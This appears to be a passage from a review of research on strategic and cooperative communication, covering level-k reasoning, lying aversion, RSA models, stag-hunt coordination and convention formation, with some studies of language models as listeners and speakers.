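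Wang and colleagues then tested whether each sender looked at the payoffs her type needs. A level 1 sender should look at the results of actions S and S + b, and a level 2 sender should also look at the action one step further. Five of the six senders at levels 1 and 2 best fitted the pattern for their own type. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the screen didn't show b. Every sender had to work it out by comparing payoffs, most naturally those for S and S + b. Also, only two of the six were at level 2, and one of them fitted the level 1 pattern slightly better.

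Pupils widen with mental effort and with emotion. Shortly after senders chose a message, their pupils were larger the further the message was from the truth. When b was 2, each extra step away from the true state was associated with a pupil area about 2 percent larger. The increase could reflect the effort of deciding how much to exaggerate, or guilt.

To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues compared the senders who paid most attention to the receiver's payoffs with the other senders. When b was 2, the more attentive senders exaggerated by 0.88 steps on average, compared with 0.71 for the others. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against guilt, but a sender may also study the receiver's payoffs to work out how to exploit him.

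The recordings could also expose lies. A statistical model that used the message and the rows a sender looked at longest got the state wrong 29 percent of the time when b was 1 and 38 percent when b was 2, while the receivers' actions missed the state 59 and 78 percent of the time. Senders who knew about the model could deliberately look elsewhere.

### Limited depth or a dislike of lying

People may reveal too much because they dislike lying. In a 2005 experiment, Uri Gneezy found that people avoided some profitable choices that involved a lie, even though they would have made the same choices if no lie were involved. A level 0 sender and a sender who hates lying both report the truth, so researchers can't distinguish them by their messages alone.

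Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, compared the two explanations by asking 160 students in Hong Kong what they expected from the other side. Players worked in teams of two and exchanged predictions and reasons before choosing. In one game, a sender sees that a colour is blue or green and can say "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z, which pay the sender and receiver as follows:

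| Receiver's choice | Sender, if blue | Receiver, if blue | Sender, if green | Receiver, if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and chooses Z, so both earn 50. In the experiment, receivers earned 57.6 on average, so they profited from overcommunication here. Senders told the truth 80 percent of the time if "either" counts as true, and 93 percent of their true messages were also the most profitable given what they expected receivers to do. Only 6 percent of senders' written explanations expressed a wish to be honest, while 95 percent mentioned payoffs.

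The 93 percent is less decisive than it looks, because senders rarely had to give up much to be honest. When the colour was blue, both players wanted the receiver to know. When it was green, a sender who expected a trusting receiver could truthfully say "either" and expect to earn 50, but a sender who disliked lying would have chosen the same message.

When the colour was green, 43 percent of messages were "blue". Given the senders' own expectations, more than half of these lies earned less than another message would have. People who strongly dislike lying would be unlikely to lie when it doesn't pay.

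Lafky and colleagues also tested whether people who are honest in a task with no receiver are honest in the colour game. Each student privately saw two dice and reported the lower number, earning more for a higher report. 28 percent of reports were true. Students who were honest about the dice sent a true message in the colour game 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the rest. If "either" doesn't count as true, the rates fall to 60 and 53 percent, a gap half as large that could be due to chance. This suggests that some people avoid outright lies but are willing to be vague. Concern for the receiver seemed to matter little, since senders were about as truthful in rounds that counted towards the receiver's earnings as in other rounds.

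The best evidence for honesty comes from another game, in which senders announced their own next move to an opponent who wanted to outguess them. In about a third of their choices, senders announced their move truthfully even though it was not the best one given their expectations. Few senders mentioned honesty, though, so some may not have thought it through. Receivers earned no more than in equilibrium, so these true announcements didn't lead to overcommunication. Limited depth of reasoning therefore explains more of these results than lying aversion does, at least for stakes of this size.

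### RSA without a cooperative speaker

An RSA speaker tries to make L0 understand what she means. Zheng, Li and Beaver note in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2026) that RSA does not strictly require cooperation, but that its usual utility doesn't extend naturally to speakers whose goals conflict with the listener's. A modeller can instead use a utility that rises with L0's confidence in whatever the speaker wants him to believe.

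Suppose a head teacher wants parents to think that everyone passed a test. Either everyone passed or some but not all did, with equal probability. She can say "all passed", "some passed" or "some but not all passed". Her utility is the logarithm of the probability that L0 gives to everyone having passed, and α is 1.

If she is willing to lie, she says "all passed" two thirds of the time, whatever the results. A parent who trusts her becomes certain that everyone passed. A pragmatic listener who knows what she wants keeps his probability that everyone passed at 0.50, because her choice of words doesn't depend on the results. A single round of RSA reasoning leads him to ignore her, as he would in equilibrium under pure conflict. If he thinks there is an even chance that she is an ordinary cooperative speaker, "all passed" raises his probability to 0.67.

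If she avoids false statements but not misleading ones, the listener can learn more from her than from a cooperative speaker. The table gives his probability that not everyone passed, after he hears "some passed":

| Speaker | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Truthful, but wants to impress | 0.75 | 0.94 |

When a cooperative speaker could say "some but not all", as in the earlier class test, a listener can no longer infer "not all" from "some". A head teacher who wants to impress would never say "some but not all". She says "some passed" whenever someone failed, and usually says "all passed" when that is true. A listener who knows she is biased can therefore again infer from "some passed" that not all did.

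Real speakers also mislead through what they imply. Zheng and colleagues describe a flight attendant under cross-examination about whether she falsified an incident report. She answers that, to her knowledge, a colleague once "corrected" one. A listener who assumes she is cooperative takes this as a denial, though she hasn't denied anything. A more suspicious listener sees that her answer gives her an advantage for now, but that she may lose it if an inconsistency comes to light.

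To study such answers, Zheng and colleagues collected 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American criminal trials and had people annotate some of them. Their method, which is not an RSA model, scores how much each answer helps or harms the speaker's case, partly by whether it breaks Grice's maxims. The scores were good but imperfect predictors of people's judgements of who came out ahead.

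They also compared language models with the human annotators. Larger models agreed more with people, but models trained to reason at length often did worse, particularly at recognising when an answer had harmed the speaker. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake with the flight attendant. It noticed that she had evaded the question but concluded that this had hurt her case, when it had helped.

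## Reasoning between partners who share a goal

Two people with no reason to mislead each other can still fail to cooperate, because each has to guess what the other will do. Suppose Anna and Ben can each hunt stag or hare. It takes two hunters to catch a stag but only one to catch a hare. Their payoffs, with Anna's first, are:

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Anna hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
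| Anna hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players do best if they hunt stag together, but level-k reasoning alone never leads them to do so. A level 1 player expects a partner who chooses at random, so stag is worth 4.5 to her on average and hare 7.5. She hunts hare, and so does everyone at a higher level.

### What an announcement adds

In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2010) model games in which players can say what they intend to do before they act. They assume that level 0 players choose at random, announce their choice truthfully and ignore what they hear, and that anyone with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth.

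Suppose only Anna can speak. A level 1 Anna thinks Ben won't listen, so she says "hare" and hunts hare. A level 1 Ben believes whatever he hears. A level 2 Anna expects this, so she says "stag" and hunts stag. A level 2 Ben expects to hear "hare", but if he hears "stag" he attributes it to an honest level 0 player and hunts stag too. Two steps of reasoning are enough to catch the stag, and further steps don't change the outcome.

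If both players can speak, level 1 players plan to do whatever the other announces. They don't yet know what that will be, so they make their own announcements at random. As a result, two level 1 players hunt different animals half the time. Players at level 2 and above say "stag" and hunt stag. If a share p of players are at level 1 and the rest are higher, the average payoff is 9 − 2p when one player speaks and 9 − 3p² when both do. Two announcements give a higher average payoff than one if p is below two thirds.

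The economist Robert Aumann objected that an announcement of "stag" should prove nothing, because even if Anna means to hunt hare, she gets 8 instead of 7 if Ben hunts stag. In the level-k model Ben believes her anyway, because he thinks she may be too naive to exploit him. Ellingsen and Östling argue that people listen to messages because they doubt that their partner is fully rational. The result also depends on the small preference for honesty, without which announcements would have no effect in the model.

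Talking does help in stag hunt experiments. Ellingsen and Östling cite one by Russell Cooper and coauthors (1992), in which one-way announcements made people more willing to take the risky option and two-way announcements did so even more. This result fits the model if fewer than two thirds of players are at level 1. It also fits the simpler idea that people usually keep their word and expect others to, so it is weak evidence of how many steps of reasoning they take.

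Announcements can also make players worse off. Suppose each of two players can insist or give way. If only one insists, she gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both give way, they get 2.5 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. With one-way announcements, when both players are at level 1 or above, one always insists and the other gives way, so they average 2. Without announcements, players at levels 1 and 3 give way and only level 2 players insist. If fewer than a third of players are at level 2 and the rest are at levels 1 and 3, they average more than 2 without announcements.

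### Asking what "we" should do

Anna could also choose stag without any announcement, by team reasoning. She would look for the combination of choices that is best for the pair, which is stag and stag, and do her part. Bardsley and Ule (2017) stress in *Focal Points Revisited* that a team reasoner does this without first predicting what her partner will choose. Anna's depth of reasoning doesn't matter, because she isn't reasoning about what Ben thinks.

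Team reasoning and level-k reasoning are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same choice. Suppose two players see the amounts 10, 10, 10 and 9, and win an amount only if they both choose the same one. If each picks a 10, they match only a third of the time and win 3.33 on average, but if both pick the 9, they are sure to win 9. A team reasoner therefore chooses the 9, which is also what people most often choose. But a level 1 player will choose the 9 too if she sorts the options into "a 10" and "the 9" and expects her partner to be equally likely to choose either kind.

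Researchers have tried to separate the explanations by measuring what stands out to people. In a 1994 study by Judith Mehta and coauthors, people who had to name the same whole number as a partner tended to say 1, although 1 was not the most common answer when people could name any number. A level-k model that starts from what people would pick anyway can't easily explain this. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two further experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

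Small conflicts of interest seem to disrupt coordination. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that people often coordinated on a salient label when each option paid both players the same amount. The players often failed to coordinate when their payoffs differed even slightly.

A level-k model can explain this failure if level 0 players are drawn to their own higher payoff. Suppose Anna and Ben each have to choose a building to meet at. Meeting at the famous one pays Anna $101 and Ben $100, and meeting at the other pays Anna $100 and Ben $101. At level 1, Anna goes to the other building because she expects Ben to choose the one that pays him more, and Ben goes to the famous building because he expects Anna to do the same. At level 2 both switch buildings, so they miss each other again. They meet only if one is at an odd level and the other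 at an even one, so partners at the same level never meet.

Team reasoners should find this easy, since a difference of a dollar is trivial compared with what both lose by missing each other. The failures therefore suggest that people stop thinking as a team when their interests diverge even slightly. Yet Crawford and colleagues interpret some other results from the same study as team reasoning. In one of its games, people had to choose the same segment of a disc, and shading made one segment unique. Bardsley and Ule point out that another research group saw essentially the same behaviour and took it as evidence for a level-k style theory.

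Bardsley and Ule ran an experiment to separate the two explanations, using a game that the economist Herbert Gintis described in 2003. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they don't, each loses the larger number. Against a partner who chooses at random, the best choices are 2 and 3, which lose 5.2 on average, while choosing 10 loses 8. Two team reasoners would both choose 10. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning, although many people did something else. In harder versions of the game, a few more choices looked like responses to random play.

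This counts against level-k models that start from random choice, but not against those that start from salience. If naive players choose 10 a quarter of the time and otherwise pick another number at random, choosing 10 loses 5 on average and choosing 2 or 3 loses 6, so a level 1 player should also choose 10. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to measure how often people choose 10 when they have no one to coordinate with.

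### Planning together instead of reasoning further

Partners can also use a joint plan to interpret each other's words. In an experiment with 21-month-olds by Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010), an adult asked for an object when there were two of the same kind, equally far from the child but only one within the adult's easy reach. Children fetched the one farther from the adult more often when her hands were free than when they were full. They seemed to realise that an adult with free hands would have picked up the nearer one herself.

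Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, built this kind of inference into a simulation. Two partners stand on a grid with several coloured shapes, and only the signaler knows which one is the target. She can walk to it herself, name one of its features or give up. If she names a feature, the receiver walks to one of the shapes. Both partners earn 8 points if either reaches the target, and both lose a point for every step either takes.

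In the joint-planning model, each partner imagines how a single planner who cared about both of them would divide the work. A receiver who hears "red" therefore favours red items that are easier for him to reach than for the signaler. Stacy and colleagues compared this with an RSA model in which the signaler considers the effort of walking when deciding whether to speak, but the receiver reasons only about her words.

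With nine items on the grid, the joint-planning model earned 72 percent of the points possible with perfect information, and the RSA model earned 4 percent. A third model, which divided the work sensibly but chose at random among true words, earned 19 percent, so both the division of work and the choice of words mattered.

Stacy and colleagues then varied the depth of each partner, with six items on the grid. In both models the deepest pair did best, earning about 16 to 25 percent more than the simplest pair. But the simplest pair with joint planning still beat the deepest pair without it:

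| Pair | Barrier near the receiver | Barrier near the signaler |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest, with joint planning | 78% | 64% |
| Deepest, RSA only | 50% | 45% |

The barrier made some items harder to reach. When it was near the signaler, the receiver was responsible for more of the grid, so the division of work gave him less information about what she meant.

Joint planning did better partly because of the task. The items' positions carried information that the RSA receiver ignored, and the scores cover only rounds in which asking for help was the best plan. That positional information wouldn't exist in a conversation about something neither partner can fetch. The simulation shows that a plan can replace several rounds of reasoning, but it doesn't show how often people use one.

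### When the speaker reasons further than the listener

In both of Stacy and colleagues' models, the worst pair was a deep signaler with a literal receiver. The game with the blue square, the blue circle and the green square can show why. Suppose α is 4 and the speaker can also say "blue square", but a second word lowers the speaker's utility by 0.3. The listener picks the object he thinks most likely and guesses if two are tied.

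S1 expects a literal listener, who would have to guess after hearing only "blue" or "square", so she says "blue square" 71 percent of the time when she means the blue square. S2 expects L1, who gives the blue square a probability of 0.76 after either word alone, so she says "blue square" only 31 percent of the time.

| Speaker | Words used on average | L0 picks the blue square | L1 picks the blue square |
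|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.7 | 85% | 100% |
| S2 | 1.3 | 65% | 100% |

The extra round of reasoning lets S2 use fewer words, with no loss if the listener is L1. If he is literal, she does much worse than S1 would. A speaker who isn't sure how far her listener reasons is therefore safer assuming too little reasoning than too much.

Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, tested a similar mismatch with artificial listeners that had to learn what colour and shape words mean. (They number every step, so their L2 and S3 are L1 and S2 here.) They expected listeners to learn best from a speaker whose depth matched their own. Instead, both kinds of listener learned more from S1. When they later had to identify objects from S1's descriptions, their accuracy was:

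| Listener | Learned from S1 | Learned from S2 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| L1 | 84.8% | 83.2% |

S1 was a better teacher because it used more words, which gave more information about each object. Reasoning about the speaker during learning also helped, by about four percentage points with either teacher.

Depth of reasoning mattered less once a listener had learned the words. Naszádi and colleagues added a round of reasoning about the speaker to a listener that had learned literally. This raised its accuracy from 80.5 to 81.2 percent when the speaker was S2 and hardly changed it when the speaker was S1. Switching the speaker from S2 to S1 raised accuracy by four or five points, with or without the added round. The listener still misunderstood some words, and an extra word from the speaker made up for this better than an extra round of reasoning did.

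### Finding out how a partner reasons

Partners who interact repeatedly can learn how many levels of reasoning the other uses. Suppose Ben thinks Anna is equally likely to be S1 or S2, and finds out after each round which object she meant. S2 uses a single word for the blue square 69 percent of the time, and S1 does so 29 percent of the time. Ben's probability that Anna is S2 rises to 0.70 after she does this once and to 0.93 after she does it three times. Anna can learn about Ben in the same way. If he picks the wrong object after "blue", he is not L1, and she should use more words.

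People do adjust to their partners, as in the reference game where adults drew weaker inferences from a four-year-old's message than from an adult's. But they may consider more than a partner's ability. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites a study in which people drew weaker inferences from an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT instead of an adult, even though they rated ChatGPT's ability highly. They may have thought ChatGPT could choose its words carefully but doubted that it had done so for them.

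### Dividing the effort

A speaker can put effort into a fuller description or give a shorter one that the listener has to work out. Das and colleagues measured this trade-off with 114 people who monitored four simulated drones. Each drone had six readings, such as battery and altitude, and people had to click on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about some of the problems to come. A voice assistant then gave alerts. For half the participants, it described the problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. For the others, an RSA-based planner decided what to mention, when, and how fully, using a model of what the listener already knew. It might say only "battery low" to someone who already expected trouble with drone 3's battery.

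People who heard the planner's incomplete alerts clicked on a correct reading first 93 percent of the time. Full alerts lasted 2.8 seconds on average and incomplete ones 1.7. People took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after an incomplete alert ended than after a full one, but because incomplete alerts were shorter, they still responded about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert.

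People with the planner also caught more problems overall, 86 percent compared with 79. Das and colleagues caution that the two assistants differed in which problems they mentioned, when they mentioned them, and how fully they described them. The planner warned people about 94 percent of the problems their briefings had left out, compared with 38 percent for the other assistant. This difference probably explains much of the gain.

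The results are weaker evidence that people reasoned about why the assistant had chosen its words. The readings were on the screen, so someone who heard "battery low" could check the four batteries and click on any that were low. Earlier tests with simulated listeners had also predicted that the planner would help well-informed people most, but in the experiment it clearly helped only those with less complete briefings, who caught 86 percent of problems instead of 75 percent.

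### Settling on short names

Partners who keep talking about the same things can both avoid this effort by forming a convention. In a repeated reference game, a speaker describes the same few pictures to the same listener many times. These are often tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, which have no standard names. Suppose two of them look a bit like dancers, and Ben doesn't know which one Anna would call "the dancer". If speakers stick to their own name for a figure nine times out of ten, hearing Anna call the first figure "the dancer" once raises Ben's probability that this is her name for it from 0.50 to 0.90. Hearing her do so again raises it to 0.99.

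Ben can now understand "the dancer" without considering what else Anna might have said, because the phrase has acquired a literal meaning for the two of them. A practised pair can therefore communicate as briefly as two deep reasoners while reasoning very little about each other, so short messages and few errors are not good evidence of deep reasoning.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments with people. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found in 1964 that speakers shorten their descriptions when they repeat them. In larger experiments by Robert Hawkins and coauthors in 2020, pairs used fewer words and understood each other better as they went on. The meanings of words became stable within each pair, but different pairs settled on different names for the same tangram. Speakers mostly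 dropped words like "the" and "with" and kept the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Vaduguru and colleagues tested whether a language model would form conventions if its training rewarded only success and brevity. In simulated games, the model produced several descriptions of a picture, and a second model chose a picture based on each one. The training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct choice.

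The trained model then played with human listeners, who saw each picture five times. Over a game, its descriptions became 41 percent shorter with photographs and 29 percent shorter with tangrams, while listeners' success rose by about 15 percent and 27 percent, respectively. In one game, it first mentioned a figure's "triangle tail" and later left this out without confusing the listener. A version trained only for success made its descriptions 7 percent longer during the game, and with a version trained only for brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

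The training rule only favours short descriptions that have worked. It doesn't include a speaker who imagines a listener, which supports the idea that conventions can form without deep recursion. But the model had already been trained on large amounts of human writing, and may have learned to shorten repeated descriptions from that. Some human speakers in the same task settled on short, consistent names. Others kept inventing long new descriptions, and their listeners took longer to respond.
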